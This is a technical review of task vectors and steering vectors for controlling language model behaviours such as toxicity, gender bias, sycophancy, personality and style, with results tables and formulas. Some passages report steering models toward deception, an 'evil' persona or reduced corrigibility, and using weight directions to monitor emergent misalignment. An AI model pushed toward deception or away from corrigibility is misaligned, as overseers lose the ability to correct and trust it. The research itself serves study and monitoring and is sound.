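# Fine-grained control of language model behaviour with task vectors and steering vectors

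## Task vectors, steering vectors and the attributes they were first tested on

Task vectors and steering vectors are lists of numbers that change how a trained language model behaves. Researchers add task vectors to the model's weights and steering vectors to its activations. Early work applied both to broad attributes, mainly toxicity, sentiment and gender bias. Whether they can also control a much narrower behaviour, such as flattering users without agreeing with everything they say, depends on how researchers build the vector and what they measure afterwards.

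A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from an input, so they differ between prompts and between tokens. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Most steering changes this vector. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1.5 billion weights but only 1,600 numbers per position in its residual stream, so a task vector, which changes the weights, is far larger than a steering vector.

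Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific body of text, so that its weights shift towards producing text of that kind. Updating every weight is expensive in a large model. Low-rank adaptation, the technique that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer with the original weight matrix $\theta_0$ and input $x$ then gives the output

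$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns, and $r$ (the rank) is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, the thin pair holds about 262,000 numbers against 16.8 million in the full matrix. After training, one can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ to $\theta_0$ and throw the adapter away. The product is therefore itself a difference between fine-tuned and original weights, which makes a LoRA adapter a convenient source of task vectors.

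### Task vectors

The definition comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Take a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task, and subtract the weights it had before:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

The steering coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change (papers also call it a scaling term, a multiplier or an injection coefficient). Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and values between 0 and 1 give a model between the original and the fine-tuned one. Negative values move the weights away from what the fine-tuning taught, which is called negation. Negation can remove an unwanted behaviour by fine-tuning the model to show that behaviour and then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights.

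Task vectors can also be added together. When Ilharco and colleagues summed pairs of them from eight image-classification tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. With all eight summed, it kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to 0, and they speculated that this is why the sums worked. Vectors for related tasks, such as reading digits in two different datasets, were more similar. The arithmetic requires models with the same architecture, and all of their experiments used models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Later methods don't require fine-tuning.

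### Steering vectors

A steering vector is added to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built one from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer for both, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at that layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

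A single pair brings a lot of accident with it, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair was the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for its opposite. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the activations at the answer letter in pair $i$, the vector is

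$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right).$$

The question is the same in both halves of a pair, so much of what it contributes to the activations cancels. The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two group averages, and that second form works for unpaired examples too. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives it for a set $D_+$ of texts that show a behaviour and a set $D_-$ of texts that do not:

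$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{q \in D_-} a(q).$$

This is the difference-in-means vector, and $D_+$ and $D_-$ together are its contrast set. Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is again the steering coefficient.

The choice of $D_-$ affects the resulting vector. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasting a behaviour with its opposite from contrasting it with its absence. For praise, the opposite would be criticism, and the absence would be an answer that doesn't judge the user's work. The two resulting vectors may not point in the same direction. When no matched counterexamples exist, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset. In every version, the vector captures any average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. This is one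 source of entanglement, where changing one behaviour also changes another.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, a family of dialogue models from Meta. One was corrigibility, which in their questions means agreeing to be changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a coefficient of +1 and 0.45 with -1. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, where the average was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 at -1 and 0.60 at +1, so adding the vector slightly lowered the score instead of raising it. Larger coefficients made the text worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another weakness of plain addition, which makes the same adjustment however much of the behaviour the model already shows. The same coefficient can therefore result in quite different amounts of the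 behaviour on different prompts.

### Behaviours as directions

Both methods assume that a behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the model's weights or activations. For activations this is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal, emotions and sentiment among the features to which researchers have applied it. If the assumption holds, adding more of the vector strengthens the behaviour, reversing the vector weakens it, and adding two vectors together produces both behaviours. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because it applies non-linear functions at every layer. The assumption has to be tested, and it may hold better for some behaviours than for others.

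There is some evidence that tasks and behaviours correspond to directions in weight space and activation space. In weight space, Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier findings that performance on a task rises steadily along the straight path from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, while accuracy on unrelated tasks can be maintained. In activation space, Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations from their question pairs onto two dimensions. About a third of the way through the layers, answers that showed a behaviour began to separate from answers that did not; for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the separation appeared abruptly at layer 10. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes how to quantify this separation with the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how far apart the groups are when every activation is projected onto the line through the two group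 averages. But moving a model's activations along a direction that separates two groups of examples does not necessarily change only the intended behaviour.

### The 2022 toxicity experiment

The best-known early test of negation in a language model involved toxic text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 from the Civil Comments dataset. They subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights and sampled 1,000 texts from the edited model, each after the prefix "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic output more likely. They scored the texts with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. To assess fluency, they measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a body of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

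Their comparisons included a random vector of the same magnitude as the task vector, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have done the job. They also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the toxic comments less probable. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

| Model | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
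| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above $10^{10}$ |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent eliminated toxicity by wrecking the model, so the toxicity column means little without the other column. The random vector had no measurable effect, so on this model the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

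The loss of fluency was small partly because Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient to limit it. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The main result is therefore how far toxicity fell within that limit. It fell less in smaller models, from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, the random vector alone lowered it to 3.2%. For that model, the task vector reduced the number of toxic texts in a sample of 1,000 from 37 to 25, and the random vector reduced it to 32. I would not read much into the difference between 25 and 32.

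Steering vectors had a more modest effect on toxicity. Turner and colleagues lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, another Meta model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but also raised its disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3, the toxicity score fell from 0.114 to 0.108 with almost no loss of fluency. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-2 because the prompts and toxicity scorer were different.

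### Why toxicity and gender are coarse targets

A fall from 4.8% to 0.8% doesn't show which kinds of toxic text were reduced. The toxicity score combines insults, threats and profanity, which can occur separately, so a vector that suppressed only swear words could produce the same score as one that suppressed only threats. The 2022 task vector came from whatever mixture of these the Civil Comments data contained. The toxicity-reduction prompt in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also treats slurs, profanity, hate speech, threats and demeaning language as a single target.

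*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) applied the same method to social bias, fine-tuning a model on biased sentences and then subtracting the resulting task vector. It describes toxicity as a less challenging problem than social bias. Gender bias is difficult partly because the term covers several measurements. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) reports two of them from the WinoBias dataset, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour." One measure compares accuracy on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with accuracy on sentences that contradict them, such as this one. The other compares accuracy on male and female pronouns, whatever the occupation. A model could be equally accurate on "his" and "her" overall and still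 fail on most male nurses. A third measure, from the StereoSet benchmark, is how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion of a sentence to an anti-stereotyped one.

These measures can also give conflicting results about whether an intervention worked. *DSO* (2025) distinguishes the overall balance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped decisions from the bias within each occupation. A model that favours the stereotype in half the occupations and reverses it in the other half looks perfectly balanced overall, although it is biased in every occupation. The paper finds that existing steering methods reduce the overall gap but often worsen the bias within occupations. The choice of benchmark can change which method ranks higher. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) compared ways of reducing bias in Mistral 7B, and steering vectors did better than fine-tuning on the gender part of the CLEAR-Bias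 benchmark (77.6 to 63.3) but worse on StereoSet (62.5 to 72.6). *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that some of StereoSet's gender items may count as stereotypes only because they contain gendered words.

The contrast sets are often just as loose. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) computes its gender direction from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", which mention no occupation and express no stereotype. One has to test whether such a direction also affects which gender the model associates with nursing. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) does this with separate tasks, one in which the model fills in a missing pronoun and one in which it guesses a named person's job.

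### Judges and checks on general ability

Researchers could measure toxicity with existing classifiers, but for flattery or needless hedging they usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores outputs against a written rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour they were steering. They warn that such scores can shift with the wording of the rubric and that judges have biases, though the ratings they checked by hand agreed well with their own. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, used a smaller OpenAI model to give two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. When they tuned each method to amplify a trait, they considered only settings with a coherence score of at least 70, because a high trait score means little if the text is incoherent.

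Two standard tests of general ability are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, and GSM8K, which has mathematical word problems. It helps to run both because one score can fall much more than the other. In experiments by Perin and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary fine-tuned task vector for an "evil" persona raised the trait score from 0 to 95.6. MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 65.2%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.1% to 60.0%. The task vector for sycophancy raised its trait score from 3.6 to 89.6 and lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about one point. Neither test measures tone, so a sycophancy vector could also make every answer warmer, longer or less formal without lowering either score.

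## Which behaviours are specific enough to control separately

A behavioural dimension is a property of a model's output that someone can score on a scale and that can, in principle, change while other such properties stay the same. "Quality" doesn't meet the first condition unless somebody writes a rubric that different raters apply in the same way. "Brief" and "detailed" are not separate dimensions, because they are two ends of one scale and no vector can raise both.

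Topics, tasks, instructions and personas fall outside the definition. A topic is what a text is about, and an answer about tax law can be dry or funny. A task is a job, such as classifying an image. An instruction like "answer in three bullet points" applies to one prompt, and the model either follows it or doesn't. A persona combines several traits. Steering a model to talk like a pirate changes its vocabulary, grammar and attitude together, and a high pirate score doesn't show how much each one changed.

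Bundles also seem harder to steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 examples for each, and compared them with simply telling the same model whom to imitate. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behaviour:

| Category | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
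| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format cues, the remaining category, were mixed. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but they steered only at layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for the personas. Average coherence was also only 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, so the 90.8 for personality traits makes the method look better than it is. The ranking also differs in their sweep over coefficients, where archetypes and style cues reached higher peaks than personality traits. Public figures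 came last in both analyses, so that result is firmer.

### What "finer" can mean

Fine-grained control can mean controlling a narrower behaviour, such as sycophantic praise rather than sycophancy in general. It can also mean controlling how much a behaviour changes, such as making a letter slightly more formal, or changing it only in some contexts, such as making a model more cautious about drug doses but not about recipes. A method can work for one of these and not for the others.

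Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested narrowness directly. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) and three levels of detail in each, with eight concepts per level. In the personality domain, a broad target is to express autonomy. A narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to include the word "self-authored". An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 4. These are the personality results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

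| Target | Unsteered | Difference-in-means vector | Trained vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | 0.45 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Manner of expression | 0.79 | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.02 |
| Exact wording | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.34 | 2.87 |

The trained vector comes from RePS, which optimises the vector on preferred and rejected answers instead of subtracting averages. Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades at finer levels. In this domain, though, the difference-in-means vector works at least as well on the manner of expression as on the broad aim, but has no effect on exact wording. The other two domains show nearly the same pattern (3.12, 2.70 and 0.14 for language features; 2.79, 2.83 and 0.07 for sentiment). Requiring a particular string is closer to an instruction than to a behaviour, so the failure there is weak evidence about whether praise can be controlled separately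 from agreement.

The middle row matters more here. Xu and colleagues scored the target concept, fluency and instruction-following, but did not check what else changed. The narrower behaviour appeared, but nobody knows whether other behaviours changed with it, because a vector for self-directed choice could score 3.17 by making the model more autonomous in every way.

Control of the amount runs into the fact that most contrast sets record only presence and absence. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used graded scores instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, which gave each character a score $s_i$ on each trait. They then recorded activations while the model answered ordinary questions in character, averaged them over characters with the same score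 to get $a_i$, and fitted

$$s_i = w^\top a_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is the direction for the trait, $b$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the error. To test the extraversion direction, they gave the model ten statements and had it choose the five that fitted it best. The number of extraverted choices rose with the coefficient, but in uneven steps. In Bas and Novak's experiments, expression of a trait rose with the coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, so doubling the coefficient will often fail to double the behaviour.

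Measuring the amount is a problem too. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that rewording a questionnaire item can shift a model's trait score even when the meaning stays the same. Their alternative uses three kinds of prompt: one that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. A judge scores the answers to the first two, which gives $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. The neutral score then depends on where the neutral activations lie between the others:

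$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}), \qquad c = \frac{\langle v_n, v_p\rangle}{\langle v_p, v_p\rangle}.$$

Here $v_p$ runs from the average discouraged activation to the average promoted one, and $v_n$ runs from the same point to the average neutral one. If the average neutral activation lies halfway between the other two, $c$ is 0.5. Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores. However, the two ends of the scale come from an LLM judge, and the method assumes that the behaviour changes evenly between them.

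A constant vector applies in every context, so it can't by itself be restricted to questions about drug doses and not affect recipes. Context can also interfere with steering. When Frising and Balcells put a description of an extraverted character in the prompt, their extraversion vector no longer had a visible effect, whatever the coefficient.

### Kinds of candidate

The easiest candidates to score are text properties that a program can compute: reading difficulty, formality, length and lexical diversity. A text-rewriting benchmark, described in the section on success measures, relies on scores of this kind. A common measure of reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an estimate of the years of American schooling a reader needs:

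$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

Such a score needs no judge, but its formula ties it to other properties of the text. Splitting long sentences lowers the reading grade even if the vocabulary stays just as hard. Lexical diversity, in its simplest form the number of distinct words divided by the total, tends to fall as a text gets longer because common words recur. Steering length is therefore likely to change this measure of diversity, regardless of the model's activations.

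Designers of chat systems mostly request conversational behaviours. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 research papers on conversational agents and collected 462 different style words from their prompts. Three-quarters of the words occurred only once. Dropping rare words and merging near-synonyms left twelve features: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. Several of these are broad. "Helpful" could cover initiative (volunteering next steps), disclosure of uncertainty and much else, and these narrower behaviours are easier to define separately.

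Character traits such as humour, optimism and sycophancy are more about an answer's attitude than its form, and scoring them usually requires a judge. A trait with a familiar name may still have more than one dimension, as a later section shows for sycophancy.

The Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) are the broadest candidates for separate control. Psychologists identified them by finding which questionnaire answers vary together across people. In the questionnaire that Frising and Balcells used, each trait has ten items, and those for agreeableness include having a soft heart, taking an interest in people and not insulting them. A model could stop insulting people without becoming more interested in them. Frising and Balcells suggest that combining such different behaviours in one trait may be one reason why their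 vectors had little effect on open-ended text.

### A taxonomy of 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to list narrow behaviours and test them all in the same way. Its 67 behaviours fall into seven groups: core assistant behaviour, coding, research, tutoring, customer and emotional support, creative writing, and safety. Many are narrower than anything in the earlier work on toxicity. The list includes using analogies, attaching named sources to claims, adding humour, avoiding new software libraries, making the smallest possible fix to a piece of code, and asking before an irreversible action.

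The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. They added each vector at one middle layer, which was the same for every behaviour in a given model, and generated answers to six sets of prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. They limited the coefficients to a range in which the text stayed coherent. An LLM judge marked three discrete behaviours as present or absent and scored the rest from 1 to 4, with a worked example for each rating.

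A behaviour counts as steerable if its vector moves the behaviour's score significantly in the intended direction in at least one of the six sets, after correction for multiple comparisons. A significant change in the wrong direction in any set disqualifies it. By this rule, 52 of the 67 behaviours were steerable in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Several of the fifteen behaviours that failed in Gemma-3-4B require matching something in the prompt: keeping to a required format, obeying the user's constraints, being creative within such constraints, imitating a requested style, and checking that every part of a question has an answer. This makes sense, because a vector that is the same for every prompt can't encode which format a particular user wants. But adapting to a named audience, keeping to a supplied document, and implementing a specification exactly as written also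 depend on the prompt, and all three passed. Ong and colleagues later found, however, that they had run the first two at 2.5 times the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent.

Other failures don't fit that explanation:

- flagging ambiguity
- weighing alternative explanations
- separating correlation from causation
- combining several sources
- correcting a mistake partway through an answer
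- taking responsibility for a customer's problem
- telling the user what to do next
- withholding operational detail on risky topics
- teaching through leading questions
- changing an explanation after a learner's feedback

The last two behaviours may have had few occasions to appear, because none of the six prompt sets was specifically for tutoring.

Whether a behaviour passes can depend on the model. Checking an answer by a second method was steerable in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Ong and colleagues found no usable range of coefficients for it in Gemma-3-12B. The rule also considers only a behaviour's own score, so a vector for initiative passes even if it makes every answer longer and adds more examples. To detect such effects, Ong and colleagues built a cross-effect matrix, which a later section discusses.

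The scores themselves are open to some doubt. A second LLM judge, from a different model family, ranked the answers it re-scored almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). But human ratings agreed less consistently. For 15 prominent behaviours, one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The correlation with the judge reached the researchers' preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. This check was rough, with one rater and 20 items per behaviour, but it leaves open whether the judge is scoring exactly what the names of the other eleven suggest.

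### Predicting whether a vector will work

Testing 67 vectors by generating text is expensive, and a measure that identified the hopeless ones in advance would save a lot of work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a fairly good one for multiple-choice tests. It is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

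where $\mu$ is the difference-in-means vector and each $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the activations within one half of the contrast set. The ratio is high when the two group averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them.

They measured steerability as the slope at which the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one grows with the coefficient. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets, and also after they controlled for layers. The number of dimensions over which the paired differences spread predicted steerability only weakly.

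A simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai suggests why the ratio works. They generated artificial activations from a known direction plus many interfering ones, then tried to recover the known direction with a difference in means. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the recovered vector matched the known direction, and essentially none with how much the underlying directions overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that the contrast set has missed the behaviour, in which case better examples could help.

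Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (-0.045) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bas and Novak's measure of separation ignored the scatter within each group. They measured success by the average judged score of free text rather than by a slope, so a useless vector would score well on a behaviour that the model shows without steering. They also tested only one model and one layer.

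The difference between multiple-choice tests and free text may explain much of the rest. The directions that Frising and Balcells learned separated positive from negative personality adjectives cleanly, and the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose, but they saw little effect in open-ended answers. They judged those answers by reading them and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Ong and colleagues added theirs at every token, so the results are hard to compare. For now, the signal-to-noise ratio seems to be a quick way to reject poor contrast sets, but not a good substitute for reading what the steered model writes. It also can't detect a contaminated contrast set, such as one in which every example of praise is longer than its counterpart.

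### When the concepts themselves overlap

Two behaviours can move together because their definitions overlap or because the model learned to associate them. Better methods might separate them in the second case, but not in the first. One way to tell the cases apart is to try to write a text that shows one behaviour strongly and the other weakly. For example, nobody can write an answer that is both minimal and exhaustive, but experts often give concise answers.

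Yet in practice, prompting a model to be concise also tends to make its answers seem less expert. Cho and colleagues prompted three models to be concise and had a judge compare each answer with one from a neutral prompt. The concise answer seemed more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Because these results come from prompts, they show that the behaviours are associated but not that any vector contains the association. The judge may also treat length as a sign of expertise, in which case it would mark down short answers however good they are.

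They also tried to repair such losses. When they prompted Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, the win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but the win rate for concision fell from 81% to 48%. Adding a steering vector for expertise to the concise prompt instead gave 66% for expertise and 37% for concision. Prompting for curiosity alone had lowered empathy, but prompting for both raised both, to 93% for curiosity and 88% for empathy. Concision and expertise are distinct ideas, but this model's answers apparently needed some length to seem expert to this judge.

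Ong and colleagues tested, across their whole taxonomy, whether the side effects of steering come from how the behaviours are defined. They identified pairs of behaviours that almost never scored high together in unsteered text, on the assumption that their rubrics exclude each other. If this explained the side effects, such pairs would be overrepresented among the pairs with significant side effects. But in Gemma-3-4B they made up 13.3% of all pairs tested and 12.8% of those with significant side effects, and the other two models gave similar results, so incompatible definitions don't seem to be the main cause. However, the test covers only mutual exclusion and would miss pairs whose rubrics reward the same sentence.

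Hedging is one such case. The taxonomy includes disclosing uncertainty, keeping claims within the evidence, and being cautious about numbers, all of which were steerable in Gemma-3-4B. An answer that gives a range and expresses doubt about it would tend to score higher on all three because of how the rubrics define them. The behaviours can still be partly separated, since an answer can stay within the evidence without stating a confidence level.

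Calibrated uncertainty differs from hedging, which a judge can score from a single answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy over many answers, so about 80% of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence should be true. A vector that adds the same amount of doubt to every answer would make the model hedge even about the capital of France. It would raise the score for disclosing uncertainty, and might improve average calibration in an overconfident model, without making the model better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Testing whether a hedging vector improves this ability requires questions with known answers, including some that the unsteered model gets right and some that it gets wrong.

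## Isolating a behaviour in a model's weights

A plain task vector contains everything that changed during fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning a model on two thousand flattering replies to students' essays teaches it to flatter, but also adapts it to essays as input and teaches it the length, layout and phrasing of the example replies. Subtracting the original weights doesn't remove these other changes, because fine-tuning introduced them too. Increasing the vector's coefficient therefore strengthens them along with the flattery.

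A control run can show how large the unwanted part is. Researchers trained LoRA adapters for the Big Five traits in Llama 3.1 8B, along with a control adapter trained by the same procedure but with instructions not to vary any of the traits. In one test, they told the model, wrongly, that it had made a mistake and counted how often it apologised. The control adapter changed the apology rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Much of the apparent effect of agreeableness may therefore come from the training procedure.

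### Subtracting the opposite behaviour

One remedy is to fine-tune twice, towards the behaviour and towards its opposite, and to keep only the difference. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call this contrastive weight steering. It has four steps:

1. Have the model answer simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) that asks for the trait, such as sycophancy.
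2. Collect more answers under a system prompt that asks for the opposite.
3. Delete the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, which gives the weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
4. Subtract $\theta_-$ from $\theta_+$, and add a multiple of the difference to the model.

Deleting the system prompts means that each copy has to learn to show the behaviour without being asked. In symbols,

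$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = \tau_+ - \tau_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + k\,w,$$

where $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ are the ordinary task vectors of the two copies and $k$ is the steering coefficient. The original weights drop out of the difference.

To see why shared changes cancel, split each task vector into a part $c$ that both runs have in common and a part that is specific to one of them:

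$$\tau_+ = c + b_+, \qquad \tau_- = c + b_-, \qquad w = b_+ - b_-.$$

The common part includes the topics of the questions, the chat format and any general effect of further training. For example, in the Big Five study, an adapter trained to raise a model's initiative and another trained to lower it both reduced the model's epistemic caution, its care about what it claims to know. Subtracting one adapter from the other would remove that side effect to the extent that they share it.

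The cancellation has limits. If the sycophantic answers are longer than the blunt ones, length is part of $b_+ - b_-$ and stays in the vector. The common part may also differ somewhat between the runs, and so not cancel completely, because fine-tuning doesn't simply add independent changes to the weights. The choice of opposite also matters, as it does for steering vectors.

Fierro and Roger mainly wanted to know how far the effect generalises beyond the training questions, so they tested sycophancy on datasets that differed more from the training data than those in earlier evaluations of activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these datasets. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. The distinction matters for sycophancy because a model can sound deferential and still give the correct fact.

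A second test used a toy dataset of greatest common divisor problems in which the user suggests an answer. The suggestion was always right during training, so the model could learn to copy it, but always wrong during evaluation. Steering against sycophancy was meant to undo the copying, and weight steering again did better than activation steering.

A further test steered models towards "evil". The effect of activation steering carried over less well than that of weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. When the model reasoned before it answered, activation steering also led it to contradict its own reasoning more often. Another test started from a model that had been trained never to refuse a school maths problem. Fierro and Roger built a refusal direction using only blatantly harmful requests, then tested the model on harmful questions in the style of maths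 problems. Weight steering worked and activation steering on the same data did not, but mixing the refusals into the original training also generalised surprisingly far.

These results favour weight steering, but the comparison included few other methods and only one way of finding steering vectors. Fierro and Roger also checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could have missed, for example, that a sycophancy direction also made the model terse. However, they made little effort to optimise weight steering and regard their figures as a lower bound.

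They also used the directions for monitoring. Some narrow fine-tuning datasets make a model broadly malicious, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. With a few exceptions, the cosine similarity between a fine-tuned model's weight change and an "evil" direction indicated whether the model had been trained on such a dataset. This is some evidence that the direction corresponds to more than the wording of the training questions, and it also means that the direction is broad.

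### Setting the amount of a style

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, apply the same subtraction to writing style and measure how precisely the coefficient sets the amount. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 7,000 everyday instructions in contrasting styles, for example once concisely and once verbosely. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on each set. The difference between the two copies is what they call a style vector:

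$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_- + \lambda\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the concise model and at $\lambda = 1$ the verbose one. A value of 0.5 should give answers halfway between them, and 1.5 should give answers more verbose than any the model saw in training. To check this, Wang and colleagues rescaled each style score $M$ so that the two fine-tuned models score 0 and 1, and computed the mean squared distance from a straight line:

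$$\hat M(\lambda) = \frac{M(\lambda) - M(0)}{M(1) - M(0)}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat M(\lambda_i) - \lambda_i\right)^2.$$

They varied $\lambda$ from -0.5 to 1.5. The last column below is the square root of their error, as a percentage of the distance between the two fine-tuned models.

| Style | Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
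| Length | Tokens per answer | 39.3 | 202.7 | 12% |
| Vocabulary difficulty | Syllables per word | 1.38 | 1.89 | 4% |
| Sentence complexity | Distance between grammatically linked words | 1.97 | 3.88 | 4% |
| Negative sentiment | Classifier, 0 to 4 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 12% |
| Rudeness | Classifier, 0 to 3 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 13% |

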